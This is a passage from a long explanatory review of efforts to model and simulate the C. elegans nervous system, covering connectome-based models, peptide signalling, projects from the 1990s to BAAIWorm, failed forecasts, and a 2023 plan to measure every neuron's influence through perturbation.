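Creamer and his co-authors tested their model on worms that they had left out of the fitting. The model's predictions matched these worms' responses 92% as well as the responses of different groups of worms matched each other. If the responses in two groups had a correlation of 0.5, for example, a model that did 92% as well would have a correlation of 0.46. The 92% is therefore not the share of the activity that the model explained. The standard is fair, because a model can't reasonably be expected to match one group of worms much better than another group does, but it leaves much of the variation between worms and trials unexplained.

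The comparison with alternative models is better evidence that the wiring matters. When the researchers scrambled the connectome but kept the same number of connections, the model performed much worse. This suggests that its performance depended on the specific wiring, not just on having a sparse network with adjustable connection strengths. Adding connections that aren't in the connectome didn't improve the model's predictions of the stimulation experiments.

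The two studies are mostly compatible. Randi's team showed that synapse counts and standard assumptions aren't enough to predict how signals spread. Creamer's team showed that the same wiring can account for most of the reproducible response if researchers learn the connection strengths from recordings. So the diagram seems to constrain where signals go, but predicting them also requires measurements from the living network. Learning the strengths doesn't fully explain the difference between the results, because Randi's team also tried fitting them and got poor agreement. Their model probably also did worse because it made different assumptions about how activity changes over time, and because they compared it with perfect agreement instead of with the reproducibility of the data.

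They are harder to reconcile on neuropeptides. If peptides carry signals between neurons with no synapse, extra connections should have helped, but they didn't. This may be because the data contain few such signals. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Leifer said "most signaling is happening along the wires". Creamer added that wireless signalling may still be very important for individual connections. A model could get all 53 pairs from the mutant experiment wrong and still do well on average.

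The fitted model may also represent peptide signals as synaptic ones. If RID affects URX through a peptide, the fitting procedure can strengthen an indirect synaptic route from RID to URX until it produces the same response. The model would then predict the response correctly but through the wrong mechanism. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in either study, raised a related concern when he told The Transmitter that only the model knows where the causality comes from. He suggested testing the model on the sensory system, which biologists understand relatively well. The mutant worms could provide another test. If a model fitted to normal worms represents a peptide signal as a synaptic one, it should wrongly predict that the response will survive in the mutants.

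If "nematode-level" means working by the same mechanism as a worm, the routes that signals take matter. A model that sends signals by the wrong route can match a healthy worm but fail to match one with an altered gene.

The large-scale organisation of the wiring doesn't match that of the responses well either. The Transmitter also describes a study by Sophie Dvali and colleagues, from the same laboratory, which divided both the connectome and the atlas into communities of closely linked neurons. The communities differed across most of the brain, with the main exception of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons form a separate community in both. The most connected neurons also differed, except for the AVE pair, which is involved in backward crawling. This limits what one can conclude from Emmons's ten communities, because neurons that are closely linked in the wiring may not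 respond together.

### The peptide network

Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues built their map of peptide signals from several kinds of data. They began with a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor. They kept only those in which the receptor responded to a fairly low concentration of the peptide, which left 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes. They then used gene-expression data to find which neurons make each peptide and which have its receptor. If one neuron makes a peptide and another has the matching receptor, the first could signal to the second.

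A crucial assumption is how far the peptides can travel. The researchers rejected the strictest option, that peptides act only between neurons in the same layer of the nerve ring. For example, only the ASG neurons make a certain peptide, and their fibres lie in one layer, but neurons in all four layers have its receptor. The researchers therefore built a short-range network, which links neurons only if their fibres share a bundle, and a mid-range network, which links neurons in the same region of the body.

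Both are very dense. The table compares them with the synaptic network, the atlas, and a network of monoamine signals. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) had earlier mapped a monoamine network of this kind.

| Network | What counts as a connection | Share of possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic | A synapse in electron microscope images | 2.5% |
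| Monoamine | One neuron releases a monoamine and the other has a receptor for it | 2.4% |
| Neuropeptide, short-range | Matching peptide and receptor, with fibres in the same bundle | 34% |
| Neuropeptide, mid-range | Matching peptide and receptor, with fibres in the same body region | 44% |
| Signal propagation atlas | A consistent response when researchers activate the first neuron | 6% of the pairs measured |

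The peptide connections also mostly link different pairs of neurons than the synapses do. Only about 5% of the pairs in the short-range network have a chemical synapse as well. On OpenWorm's page for the sensory neuron CEPDR, none of the five neurons that receive the most synapses from it is among its top five peptide targets. In the atlas, the neuron that responded most strongly to CEPDR was SMDVR, which is on neither list.

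Some neurons depend almost entirely on these wireless links. The CAN neurons, which a worm needs to survive, have no chemical synapses, but the peptide network connects them to much of the nervous system. The pharynx is nearly isolated in the wiring diagram, but at least 90% of its incoming peptide connections come from outside the pharynx. Some of the most connected neurons in the peptide network, such as PVQ and PVR, are among the least studied, perhaps because they look unremarkable on the wiring diagram.

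The network shows that a third of all pairs of neurons could signal to each other, but not when they release a peptide or what effect it has. This probably explains much of the gap between its thousands of connections and the 53 pairs that Randi and his colleagues found. Their atlas also tracked responses for only 30 seconds in immobilised worms, whereas many peptides act more slowly or only in certain states. Ripoll-Sánchez and her co-authors expect the true network to be even denser, because many receptors still have no known peptide.

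### Recording worms as they move

Researchers can't see how neural activity relates to behaviour when worms are immobilised. For *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded activity across the brains of freely moving worms. They modelled how each neuron's activity relates to the worm's behaviour, then matched the results to named neurons in the connectome. The resulting atlas links neurons to behaviours such as movement and feeding, and GEN reports that it covers most of the brain's cells.

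Atanas and his co-authors found that some neurons change how they encode behaviour when the worm's state changes. This is a problem for any model with fixed connection strengths. In the linear equation above, activating a neuron always has the same average effect on the others, whatever the worm was doing beforehand. Such a model can capture a typical response, but not a neuron whose role changes between roaming and dwelling.

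Because these are passive recordings, they also can't show whether a neuron that is active during reversals helps to cause them.

### Does more data help?

Another approach is to ignore the wiring and train a general-purpose network to predict neural activity from recordings. Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, combined eight public datasets with recordings from 284 worms, some moving, some immobilised and some asleep. Together, the recordings covered 247 of the worm's 302 neurons. The task was to predict each neuron's activity about two-thirds of a second ahead.

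Neural activity changes little in that time, so a model that predicts no change is already quite accurate and hard to beat. Of the six designs the researchers tried, only the two recurrent ones, which carry information forward from earlier steps, beat this baseline.

More data helped every design. For the design that improved fastest, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that doubling the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. If this trend continued, cutting the error to a tenth would take about 35 times as much data, or recordings from nearly 10,000 worms. The trend can't continue forever, because noise in the recordings limits how accurate any prediction can be.

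There are two reasons to be cautious about the improvement. First, the researchers trained their models on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second half, so every worm in the test was also in the training data. Creamer's team used a harder test, with worms that were new to the model. Second, Zanichelli and colleagues put the useful range of the predictions at about 20 seconds. Roaming and dwelling can last for minutes, so a model with that range can't yet simulate even one of these states from start to finish. Simeon and his colleagues also say that their results fall short of long-range prediction.

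Combining recordings from different laboratories is slow. *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data* (2024, revised May 2025), by Simeon and three co-authors, makes it easier by providing public datasets of neural and connectome data.

Newer models differ in how much of the wiring they use. Morrison and Young's model of forward and backward crawling keeps the wiring and reproduces the apparently random switching between the two directions. A later version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, simulates activating the core neurons one at a time and compares the results with the measurements from Randi's atlas. This comparison is more demanding than matching ordinary activity because it subjects the model to the kind of disturbance that Skuhersky's standard requires.

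*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026), by contrast, simplifies the problem by treating neurons as independent once the worm's behaviour is known, because each experiment records only some of the neurons. In this model, if you know how the worm is moving, one neuron's activity tells you nothing more about another's. The model can predict the worm's changing shape from a neural recording left out of the training data, and it can also predict neural activity from shape. But it has no direct links between neurons, so it can't show how a signal gets from RID to URX, or what would happen to URX if someone blocked the peptide.

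## Attempts to simulate the worm, from the 1990s to 2026

Researchers began simulating the worm decades before anyone could record most of its neurons at once. They had the 1986 wiring diagram and a fair understanding of how the body moves, but almost no measurements of individual neurons. Every attempt since has combined measurements with fitted or guessed values. How much we can learn about real worms from a simulation depends largely on which of its parts were measured.

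### Crawling first

*Theory of the locomotion of nematodes* (Niebur and Erdős, 1991) started with the mechanics of the worm's body. A worm has no rigid skeleton, so its muscles work against the pressure of the fluid inside it. The model included this pressure, the elasticity of the worm's outer covering, the pull of the muscles, and friction with the surface. When Niebur and Erdős solved the equations of motion on a computer, the simulated worm crept along.

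A worm crawls by contracting its muscles in a wave. Many animals produce such waves with a central pattern generator, a circuit that can keep up a rhythm without signals from the body. Niebur and Erdős proposed that the worm relies on stretch receptors instead, so that the bend in one part of the body helps to activate the muscles nearby. In lecture slides about the work, Niebur (2008) points out that a worm can stop for any length of time, then set off again in either direction and at any speed. This would be difficult with a built-in rhythm. A worm that senses its own shape can resume the cycle where it stopped, because its posture reflects its place in the cycle.

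The neural part of the model covered the roughly 60 neurons that control crawling, with connections taken from the wiring diagram. Nobody had measured the strength of these connections or the cells' electrical properties. The second part of *Theory of the locomotion of nematodes* (Niebur and Erdős, 1993) therefore used recordings from *Ascaris*, a much larger parasitic worm whose motor neurons use graded signals. The model also assumed that the motor neurons sense stretch, a hypothesis from the 1970s. The simulated worm could crawl forward and backward, change speed, stop and restart, but it couldn't respond to touch or smell, or make the deep omega bend of a sharp turn.

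### Plans for a whole worm

In the late 1990s, two groups set out to simulate the entire nervous system. The NemaSys project at the University of Oregon planned to model each of the 302 neurons using the available anatomical and physiological data. The Perfect C. elegans Project, by researchers at Sony, Keio University and the University of Maryland, published an initial report in 1998. Skuhersky writes in Asterisk that neither project got off the ground, though the Oregon researchers did publish several models of chemotaxis and describe a robot that navigated in a worm-like way.

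The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University produced a working model of the worm's motor circuits in about 2004. The simulated worm responded to a poke on the head but did little else. The group knew which neurons were connected but not the electrical characteristics of the connections, so it used machine learning to find values that made the model respond to a poke as a real worm would. Because the group fitted the values to produce this response, the response is poor evidence that the model works like a real worm.

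Jeff Kaufman reviewed the field in 2011 in *Whole Brain Emulation* and found only these three projects that had tried to build a complete simulation. All were unfinished and had filled gaps with guesswork or with values from a computer search.

### OpenWorm and Nemaload

On 1 January 2010, the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted that his New Year's resolution was to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in neuroscience, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had put together a team. Their project, OpenWorm, aimed to build a complete, realistic model of the worm as open-source software.

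Larson described the plan in the comments on Kaufman's post. The team had already published a structural model of all 302 neurons, and would next add the connections and any available data on the cells' electrical behaviour. It would then attach this network to a simulated soft body and use the body's movements to check that the neurons were behaving sensibly. Larson knew that much of the data was missing, but argued that a simulation would show biologists exactly where the gaps were, and that the team could use provisional values, such as guesses about which synapses were inhibitory, and replace them later.

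The team built much of this framework. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a modular engine that combines simulated neurons with a fluid-dynamics simulation of soft tissue. A 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, reports that the team had connected its body model, Sibernetic, to c302, a system for building neural networks. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) reports that OpenWorm used an existing model of how the worm's neurons drive its muscles to turn the network's output into muscle contractions. But most of the provisional values remained provisional. In 2015, Larson told CNN that OpenWorm was less than a third of the way to its goal.

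OpenWorm's best-known demonstration is probably the wheeled robot. MindStudio, a software company, writes on its blog that the robot avoided obstacles and responded to stimuli using the worm's wiring, with "no hand-coded instructions". This can't be entirely right, because someone had to decide which neurons each sensor would activate and how the output of the motor neurons would set the speed of each wheel. These decisions could account for much of the robot's behaviour. For example, if the designers connect the obstacle sensor to neurons that trigger backing up, the robot will back away from walls even if most of the network does nothing useful. One way to test this would be to scramble the wiring between the sensors and the wheels and see whether the robot still avoids obstacles. Similar design decisions could also account for the behaviour of newer robots, such as the legged one in *Innate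 Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot*, which runs on a model of the worm's whole nervous system.

David Dalrymple, then at MIT, thought that OpenWorm's approach started with the wrong data. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. His own project, Nemaload, would use optogenetics to disturb individual neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded. A statistical model would analyse each result immediately and choose the most informative neuron to disturb next.

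Dalrymple left Nemaload in 2012, before it had produced a simulation, and later wrote that $1 million in seed funding would have kept it going. Skuhersky puts more weight on timing. The standard way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was patch clamping, which involves attaching an electrode to the cell. Even a skilled experimenter could do this for only about three neurons at once. Brighter calcium indicators, which made it practical to record many neurons together, appeared between 2013 and 2015.

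The signal propagation atlas of 2023 suggests that money alone would not have been enough. Randi and his colleagues did much of what Dalrymple had proposed, with better tools than were available in 2012, but they covered only part of the nervous system, and many of their measurements were inconclusive.

### BAAIWorm

Lei Ma and colleagues from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, one of the most detailed attempts so far, in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, an account from Ma's own institution, describes a model of the worm's nervous system connected to a model of its body in a three-dimensional environment.

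Sources disagree about how much of the nervous system it includes. The centre says that the network simulates all 302 of the worm's neurons. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a 2025 essay by a researcher who studied worms as a graduate student, says that it has only 136, fewer than half. The team may have modelled all 302 individually but connected only 136 into the network that drives the body.

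BAAIWorm models each neuron in unusual detail. Simpler models treat a neuron as a single compartment with the same voltage everywhere. *Functionality and Robustness of Injured Connectomic Dynamics in C. elegans*, for example, uses an equation of this form for every neuron:

C dV/dt = −G(V − E) − I_gap − I_syn + I_ext

V is the neuron's voltage and C is its capacity to store charge. The first term on the right is the current that leaks through the membrane. This leak pulls the voltage back toward a resting value, E, at a rate that depends on G. The other terms are the currents through gap junctions and chemical synapses, and any current the experimenter injects. In that study, C, G and E are the same for every neuron, so the neurons differ only in their connections.

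BAAIWorm divides each neuron into several compartments, each with its own voltage, so a signal can weaken or change as it travels along the cell. It also places synapses and gap junctions at particular points on the neuron's branches. Researchers disagree about whether simulating the worm requires this much detail. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses one compartment per neuron, and argues that this suits cells with graded signals better than the usual multi-compartment models of spiking neurons. Adding compartments also adds values that modelers have to measure or guess.

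Ma's team took the connections and some electrical properties from experiments. It then adjusted the unknown values, such as the strength of each connection and the delay at each synapse, until the simulated neurons matched electrical recordings from real worms. This improves on fitting the model to a behaviour, as the Hiroshima researchers did, because recordings show some of what happens inside the nervous system. But matching the recordings used for tuning doesn't show that the model can predict new ones.

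BAAIWorm's body is a mesh of 3,341 tetrahedra (solid shapes with four triangular faces) with 96 muscles in four rows of 24. A real worm has 95 of these muscles, and the team added one to make the body symmetrical and easier to compute. To save more computation, BAAIWorm calculates thrust and drag on the surface of the body as it moves instead of simulating the surrounding fluid in full.

The two models run in a closed loop, where the network moves the body and the body's new sensations feed back into the network. At each step, the simulated worm senses the concentration of food where it is. This changes the network's activity, which contracts the muscles and moves the worm to a place where the concentration may be different. According to the paper, this loop reproduces the zigzag path that real worms take toward an attractive source.

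An independent group had trouble reproducing the simulated worm's approach to food. *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)* describes the group's attempt in July and August 2025, which included nearly three weeks getting the published code to run. The simulated worm's measured distance from the food over time consistently differed from what the original paper had led the group to expect. The group looked for a fault in the code that calculates the food gradient and discussed its findings with one of the original paper's authors.

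This is a reason for doubt but not a refutation, because the group spent only four days on the behavioural tests, had just tried to adapt the code to a different kind of computer, and published no full set of results. The discrepancy could come from the model, the released code or the group's set-up. Another group would need to run the original code from many starting positions and report how often the worm gets closer to the food.

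Ma's team also altered the model's synaptic connections, which changed how the network controlled movement and how the body moved. This shows that the simulated crawling depends on the network. To show that it does so in the same way as a real worm's crawling, the alterations would need to have the same effects in the model as in living animals. For example, the team could remove the SMD neurons from the model and check whether the simulated worm turns to the wrong side more often, as real worms do when experimenters silence those neurons.

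BAAIWorm meets only a small part of Skuhersky's standard for a good simulation. It has a body, an environment and a closed loop, so researchers can disturb it and watch what it does. But it moves through fluid, and the standard requires a worm that behaves like a real one on agar. According to the essay on worm simulation, it can't learn and can only zigzag forward. It therefore can't reverse, which is one of the most common responses to a poke. It may well be stable over time, but it has few opportunities to drift because it repeats one movement.

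Padraig Gleeson, who also worked on OpenWorm, called BAAIWorm "an impressive body of work", which seems fair for a model that combines so many kinds of data. *From small brains to smart machines* (Liu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) suggests that BAAIWorm can replace some time-consuming experiments on living worms. This seems premature, since researchers could rely on the model only for experiments whose results it had already been shown to predict.

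### Why a crawling model need not work like a worm

In all these models, many different sets of values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a touch neuron excites an interneuron with strength a, and the interneuron excites a motor neuron with strength b. The motor neuron's response to a touch is then a × b. If a real worm's response is 0.6, a model with a = 0.2 and b = 3 matches it exactly, and so does one with a = 0.6 and b = 1. The two models respond differently only if someone activates the interneuron directly, which produces a motor neuron response of 3 in the first model and 1 in the second.

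A model of the whole worm has thousands of these unknown strengths, while a film of a crawling worm provides much less information, because four numbers are enough to describe most of its posture at any moment. Recording the neurons helps, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings alone are often not enough to determine a model's values uniquely.

Models with different mechanisms can also produce the same movement. Two models could each represent the worm as a row of 20 segments. In one, the head swings from side to side every two seconds, and each segment copies the bend of the segment in front after a delay of 0.1 seconds. In the other, every segment has its own two-second rhythm and runs a twentieth of a cycle, or 0.1 seconds, behind the one in front. Both worms form one full wave from head to tail and crawl identically, so a film of undisturbed crawling would not show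 which mechanism produced it.

Suppose an experimenter holds the tenth segment straight. In the first model, the segments behind it soon go straight too because they have no bend to copy, while in the second they keep bending. A disturbance can therefore distinguish between mechanisms that look the same in normal crawling.

Researchers have built working models of both kinds. The model in *Gait modulation in C. elegans* (Boyle, Berri and Cohen) generates the wave through sensory feedback, as Niebur and Erdős's did. It reproduces the gradual change from crawling on dense gel to swimming in liquid, which is a harder test than crawling alone. *Robust undulatory locomotion through neuromechanical adjustments in a dissipative medium* (Ishimoto, Moreau and Herault, 2025) instead combines an internal rhythm with feedback about the mechanical load on the body, and its simulated worm also crawls and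 swims. *Forward and backward locomotion patterns in C. elegans* cites experimental evidence that feedback about the body's own shape is essential for the worm's movement. This counts against models with no feedback, but it doesn't by itself rule out an internal rhythm that works with feedback.

A modeller can also tune the inputs. In *Dynamic Worm*, Kim and Shlizerman (2018) simulated the nervous system's response to injected currents and found that only precise combinations of sensory neurons and interneurons produced coherent crawling or turning. A 2019 version by Shlizerman and Kim, also titled *Dynamic Worm*, includes 279 neurons and feeds forces on the body back into the network. The need for such precise combinations might reveal something about the worm's circuits, or the model might lack something that lets a real worm move under a wide range of conditions. The simulation alone can't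 show which explanation is right.

### Forecasts and outcomes

People have repeatedly underestimated how long it would take to simulate the worm. In 2011, Dalrymple gave a forecast with probabilities in the discussion under Kaufman's post. He expected to finish in two or three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020.

| Forecaster | Forecast or estimate | Outcome |
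|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, 2011 | 76% chance of a complete functional simulation by June 2014 | None existed, and he had left the project in 2012 |
| Dalrymple, 2011 | 99.8% chance of one by January 2020 | None existed |
| A commenter on Kaufman's post, 2011 | 90% chance of no emulation by 2015 | Correct |
| Kaufman, 2011 | Ten more years for the worm, as a rough assumption | None existed in 2021 |
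| Larson, 2015 | OpenWorm 20 to 30% of the way to its goal | Skuhersky saw no substantial progress by 2025 |

A forecaster who believes in a 99.8% chance should be willing to risk $499 to win $1. Dalrymple put the chance of some disaster interrupting neuroscience at 0.04%, and the chance that the problem was hard enough to take eight years at 0.16%. He admitted he was probably falling for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but said that knowing about it didn't make it go away. The original discussion links to entries for both forecasts on the prediction site PredictionBook, although a 2021 follow-up to Kaufman's review, also titled *Whole Brain Emulation*, says nobody entered them there. A later comment reports that both forecasts turned out wrong.

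Kaufman thought that emulating a human brain might take around 350 years. Even this pessimistic estimate assumed that someone would simulate the worm by about 2021, which was too optimistic.

No large, well-funded team has worked on the problem for long, so these failures don't show how hard it would be for one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind. Still, a sensible forecast in 2011 should have allowed for the chance that funding would run out, and Dalrymple's 0.2% left almost no room for that.

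"Complete functional simulation" is also vague, and Dalrymple declined to define it more precisely. Kaufman later suggested a clearer test, which is quoted in the 2021 follow-up. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, then scan and simulate both groups. Each simulated worm should respond as its original had learned to, which requires reading connection strengths from an individual animal. It should also be able to learn something new, which requires a model whose connections can change.

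### Where the attempts stand in 2026

OpenWorm still exists, and its software and data remain public. But Skuhersky wrote in 2025 that in ten years it had made no substantial progress toward a scientific simulation of the whole brain, and blamed the lack of data. Larson had hoped to postpone that problem by using provisional values until better ones arrived, but it is still the main obstacle.

Some newer projects model less of the worm but test that part more rigorously. The network in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only the neurons that help switch the worm between forward and backward crawling, with signals from the rest of the nervous system driving them. It reproduces the switching far more realistically than earlier models of its type. It also correctly predicts the influence of many individual neurons, even though it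 wasn't built to match any one of them. It misses some of the subtler responses in the atlas. These predictions are better evidence about the worm's mechanism than BAAIWorm's zigzag, although the model has no body and covers only one part of the worm's behaviour.

Skuhersky is trying to build a simulation of the whole nervous system from new recordings. He wants to use fast microscopes to film neural activity in thousands of worms across many behaviours. He would then use symbolic regression, a machine-learning method that searches for equations to fit data, to infer the properties of each neuron and connection. The equations would be easier to check against known biology than the internal values of an opaque network. But more than one set of equations may fit passive recordings, so he would probably still need to disturb the neurons to find out which is right.

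## The plan to measure how every worm neuron affects every other

From Niebur and Erdős onward, modellers guessed or fitted how strongly each neuron influences the others, because nobody had measured it. In 2023, a group of 28 researchers, including Haspel, Boyden and Skuhersky, published a plan to measure this for the whole animal, *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*. They wrote that "data was the limiting factor all along" for OpenWorm.

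They treat each neuron and muscle cell as a function that turns inputs into an output:

y(t) = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here y(t) is the cell's activity at time t, and each x is the recent activity of a cell that influences it. The influence can travel through a synapse, a gap junction or a peptide, because f describes only its effect. Experimenters would activate neurons alone and in combination, record how all the others respond, and use the results to work out f for every cell. They would then link these functions inside a simulated body. Like Skuhersky, the researchers want the simulated worm to respond to any disturbance as a real worm would.

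The researchers need to activate neurons in combination because the effects of two neurons may not simply add up. If neuron C responds only when A and B are active together, an experimenter who activates A and B separately will see no response in C and may conclude that neither affects it. The atlas by Randi and his colleagues has this limitation.

### Why passive recording is not enough

Recording neurons without disturbing them can make a shared input look like a direct connection. Suppose neuron A excites neurons B and C, and B has no effect on C. If A's signal takes one second to reach B and two seconds to reach C, then C always becomes active one second after B. Someone who records only B and C will find that B's activity predicts C's perfectly, and will probably conclude that B excites C.

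Recording A as well may not help. If B always copies A, the recording is equally consistent with C getting its whole signal from A, its whole signal from B, or half from each. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by activating B alone. C should stay quiet if its signal comes from A, respond fully if it comes from B, and respond half as strongly if half comes from each.

Real neurons never copy each other exactly, so a long enough recording could in principle separate the influence of A from that of B. But we can tell which one matters only from the moments when A and B differ. Suppose the activity of each has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.98. The pattern they share then has a variance of 1.98, and the difference between them has a variance of only 0.02. Estimating the effect of the difference as precisely as the effect of the shared pattern would take 99 times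 as much data. If random stimulation adds one unit of independent variance to each neuron, the two variances become 2.98 and 1.02, and it would take only about 3 times as much.

Haspel and colleagues write that in recordings of a few hundred neurons, the largest patterns of activity are typically thousands of times the size of the smallest. In *Causal Perturbations to Whole Brain Emulate C. Elegans*, Kording calls estimating influences from observed activity "generally ill-posed", meaning that the data don't determine a single answer.

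Haspel's team also tested the idea on simulated networks of 100 neurons. Longer recordings reduced the prediction error somewhat, but adding artificial stimulation reduced it much more. The simulated neurons were very simple, though, so the method may work less well on real ones.

Passive recordings could still produce a model that predicts undisturbed activity. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it would take recordings from around 8,400 worms to extend the best predictions of Simeon's models from about 20 time steps to 180, or roughly two minutes. But a model that predicted activity that far ahead could have the causes wrong, as in the example of A, B and C.

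### How the experiments would work

The plan depends on automation, because it needs far more worms than people could handle. A device with tiny fluid channels would place ten paralysed worms side by side under a microscope, which would scan all of them about ten times a second. As in Randi's atlas, coloured markers would identify each neuron, so researchers could pool measurements of the same neuron from different worms.

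Aiming a laser at individual neurons requires expensive equipment, so the researchers suggest instead engineering worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive protein. A flash of light across the whole worm would activate only the neurons that carry the protein, an average of two per worm. About 13% of the worms would have no such neurons and could serve as controls.

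After the recordings, the researchers would preserve some of the worms and map their wiring and important molecules. They would also train a separate machine-learning model for each neuron to predict its output from its inputs. They estimate that one setup running continuously could process about 50,000 worms a year.

Paralysing the worms makes them much easier to image, but it also removes the changing feedback they get from their moving bodies. This feedback seems to be essential for crawling, so a function that describes a neuron in a motionless worm may not describe the same neuron in a crawling one. The researchers propose testing the finished model on existing recordings of freely moving worms, which might reveal this problem but wouldn't measure how each neuron affects the others during movement.

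### How much data it would take

The amount of data depends mainly on how complicated each neuron is. Boyden and Körding, who both helped to write the 2023 plan, return to this question in their 2025 essay. The plan itself estimates the total recording time as

T = c² × K × Δt₀

Δt₀ is the time needed to work out the function of a neuron with a single input. The researchers assume 10 seconds, which is enough for about 100 readings at ten a second.

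K is the number of terms in each neuron's function. If a neuron has 30 inputs and their effects add up, it needs 30 terms, plus one for each pair of inputs that interact. Nobody knows the right K for a worm neuron. Haspel's team uses 10,000. A K of 1,000 would be enough for any two inputs to interact, and 100,000 would allow many three-way interactions.

The last quantity, c, measures how unevenly the inputs vary. In the example of two correlated neurons, c² was 99 without stimulation and about 3 with it. The researchers expect stimulation to bring c close to 1, but cautiously assume c = 3.

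With these figures, T = 3² × 10,000 × 10 = 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours, which is just over ten days (the paper says 250 days, evidently by mistake). The same recordings would cover every neuron, because the microscope would image them all at once. The researchers suggest recording 90,000 worms for 10 seconds each. At their estimated rate, this would take one set-up just under two years, most of it spent handling the worms.

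The table applies the formula to different assumptions, always with Δt₀ at 10 seconds.

| Assumption | c | K | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of inputs simply add up | 3 | 30 | 45 minutes |
| Any two inputs can interact | 3 | 1,000 | 25 hours |
| The plan's main estimate | 3 | 10,000 | 250 hours |
| Many three-way interactions | 3 | 100,000 | about 104 days |
| The main estimate, but without stimulation | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 3,200 years |

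The last row shows why the researchers consider stimulation essential. The other rows show how much the estimate depends on K, whose value is little more than an informed guess.

The 10-second assumption may also be too optimistic. Calcium changes more slowly than voltage, so readings a tenth of a second apart will often be nearly the same. If only one reading a second added new information, Δt₀ would be 100 seconds and the main estimate would rise to 2,500 hours. The researchers reply that most worm neurons signal slowly enough for calcium imaging to be a reasonable measure of their activity. Imaging voltage directly would be faster, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the sensors give weak signals and currently work only over small fields of view.

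Short recordings are a bigger problem for peptides, because a 10-second experiment can't measure their slower effects. The functions are supposed to include peptide signals, but they would probably include only the fastest ones.

Another objection is that there are too many combinations of neurons to test. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. If each neuron has the proposed 1 in 150 chance of carrying the light-sensitive protein, both neurons in any particular pair would carry it in about four of the 90,000 worms. All three neurons in a particular group of three would carry it in 0.03 worms on average, so most of these groups would never occur. The experiment could provide rough measurements of pairs, but estimates of three-way interactions would depend heavily on natural activity and on the model's assumptions. This may be good enough, since many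 groups of three have no common target.

Choosing the stimulations more carefully could also help. *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (Morra, Fouke et al., 2026) describes a method that selects the most informative groups of neurons to activate. In experiments on larval zebrafish, one version came closest to reproducing an exhaustive map while using 5% of the trials. This is similar to what Dalrymple had planned for Nemaload, but it requires aiming light at chosen neurons, which the worm plan avoids to keep the equipment simple.

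### Pooling worms that differ

If each worm provides only 10 seconds of data, researchers have to combine measurements from thousands of animals to build the model. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age, so the combined model may not match any individual worm.

Haspel and colleagues propose to measure the variation between worms as well as the average. They would generate hundreds of simulated worms from the measured range of values and check that these vary about as much as real worms do. This is a sensible test, but data pooled from many worms might not show which values occur together in the same animal.

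For example, suppose A and B both excite C, and normally become active together. In half of all worms, A's influence is 0.2 and B's is 0.8, and in the other half the values are reversed, so C's total response is always 1. The experiments would show that both influences vary, but very few worms would have the light-sensitive protein in both A and B, so researchers might not notice that one is strong whenever the other is weak. If they then chose the two values independently for each simulated worm, C's total response would be 0.4 or 1.6 in half of them.

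A worm has little time to learn during a 10-second experiment, so its connections probably won't change much while researchers measure them. But the resulting functions can't show how experience would change those connections. The plan's minimum list of behaviours includes crawling, feeding, egg-laying, defecation and mating movements, but leaves out learning because the necessary experiments would take too long. A simulation that met these goals would be a great advance on BAAIWorm, but it would fail Kaufman's test, which requires the simulated worm to learn something new. It also wouldn't meet Zanichelli's minimum requirements for an emulation, which include connections that can grow and disappear.

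### The microprocessor test

Even complete measurements might not be enough to explain how the worm works. Jonas and Kording (spelled Körding in the 2025 essay) had earlier shown this with a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they studied a simulated MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles, as if it were an animal. Engineers know how the chip works at every level, from its transistors to the flow of its programs, so researchers can check whether an analysis is right.

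The chip's "behaviours" were three video games, including Donkey Kong. Because the chip was simulated, Jonas and Kording could record whatever they liked and perform any experiment on it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. When they applied common neuroscience methods to the results, they found interesting patterns but couldn't work out how the chip organises its processing of information. They concluded that many of these methods, "when used naïvely", don't produce meaningful understanding, and suggested that more data alone wouldn't solve this.

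The test is also a warning about relying on perturbation. *Neuroscience needs behavior* points out that even intervening on the processor didn't explain how it worked. Suppose removing a transistor stops Donkey Kong but leaves the other games running. This shows that the transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong, but not what it does. The chip has no parts dedicated to Donkey Kong, so the transistor must perform some general operation that this game happens to need.

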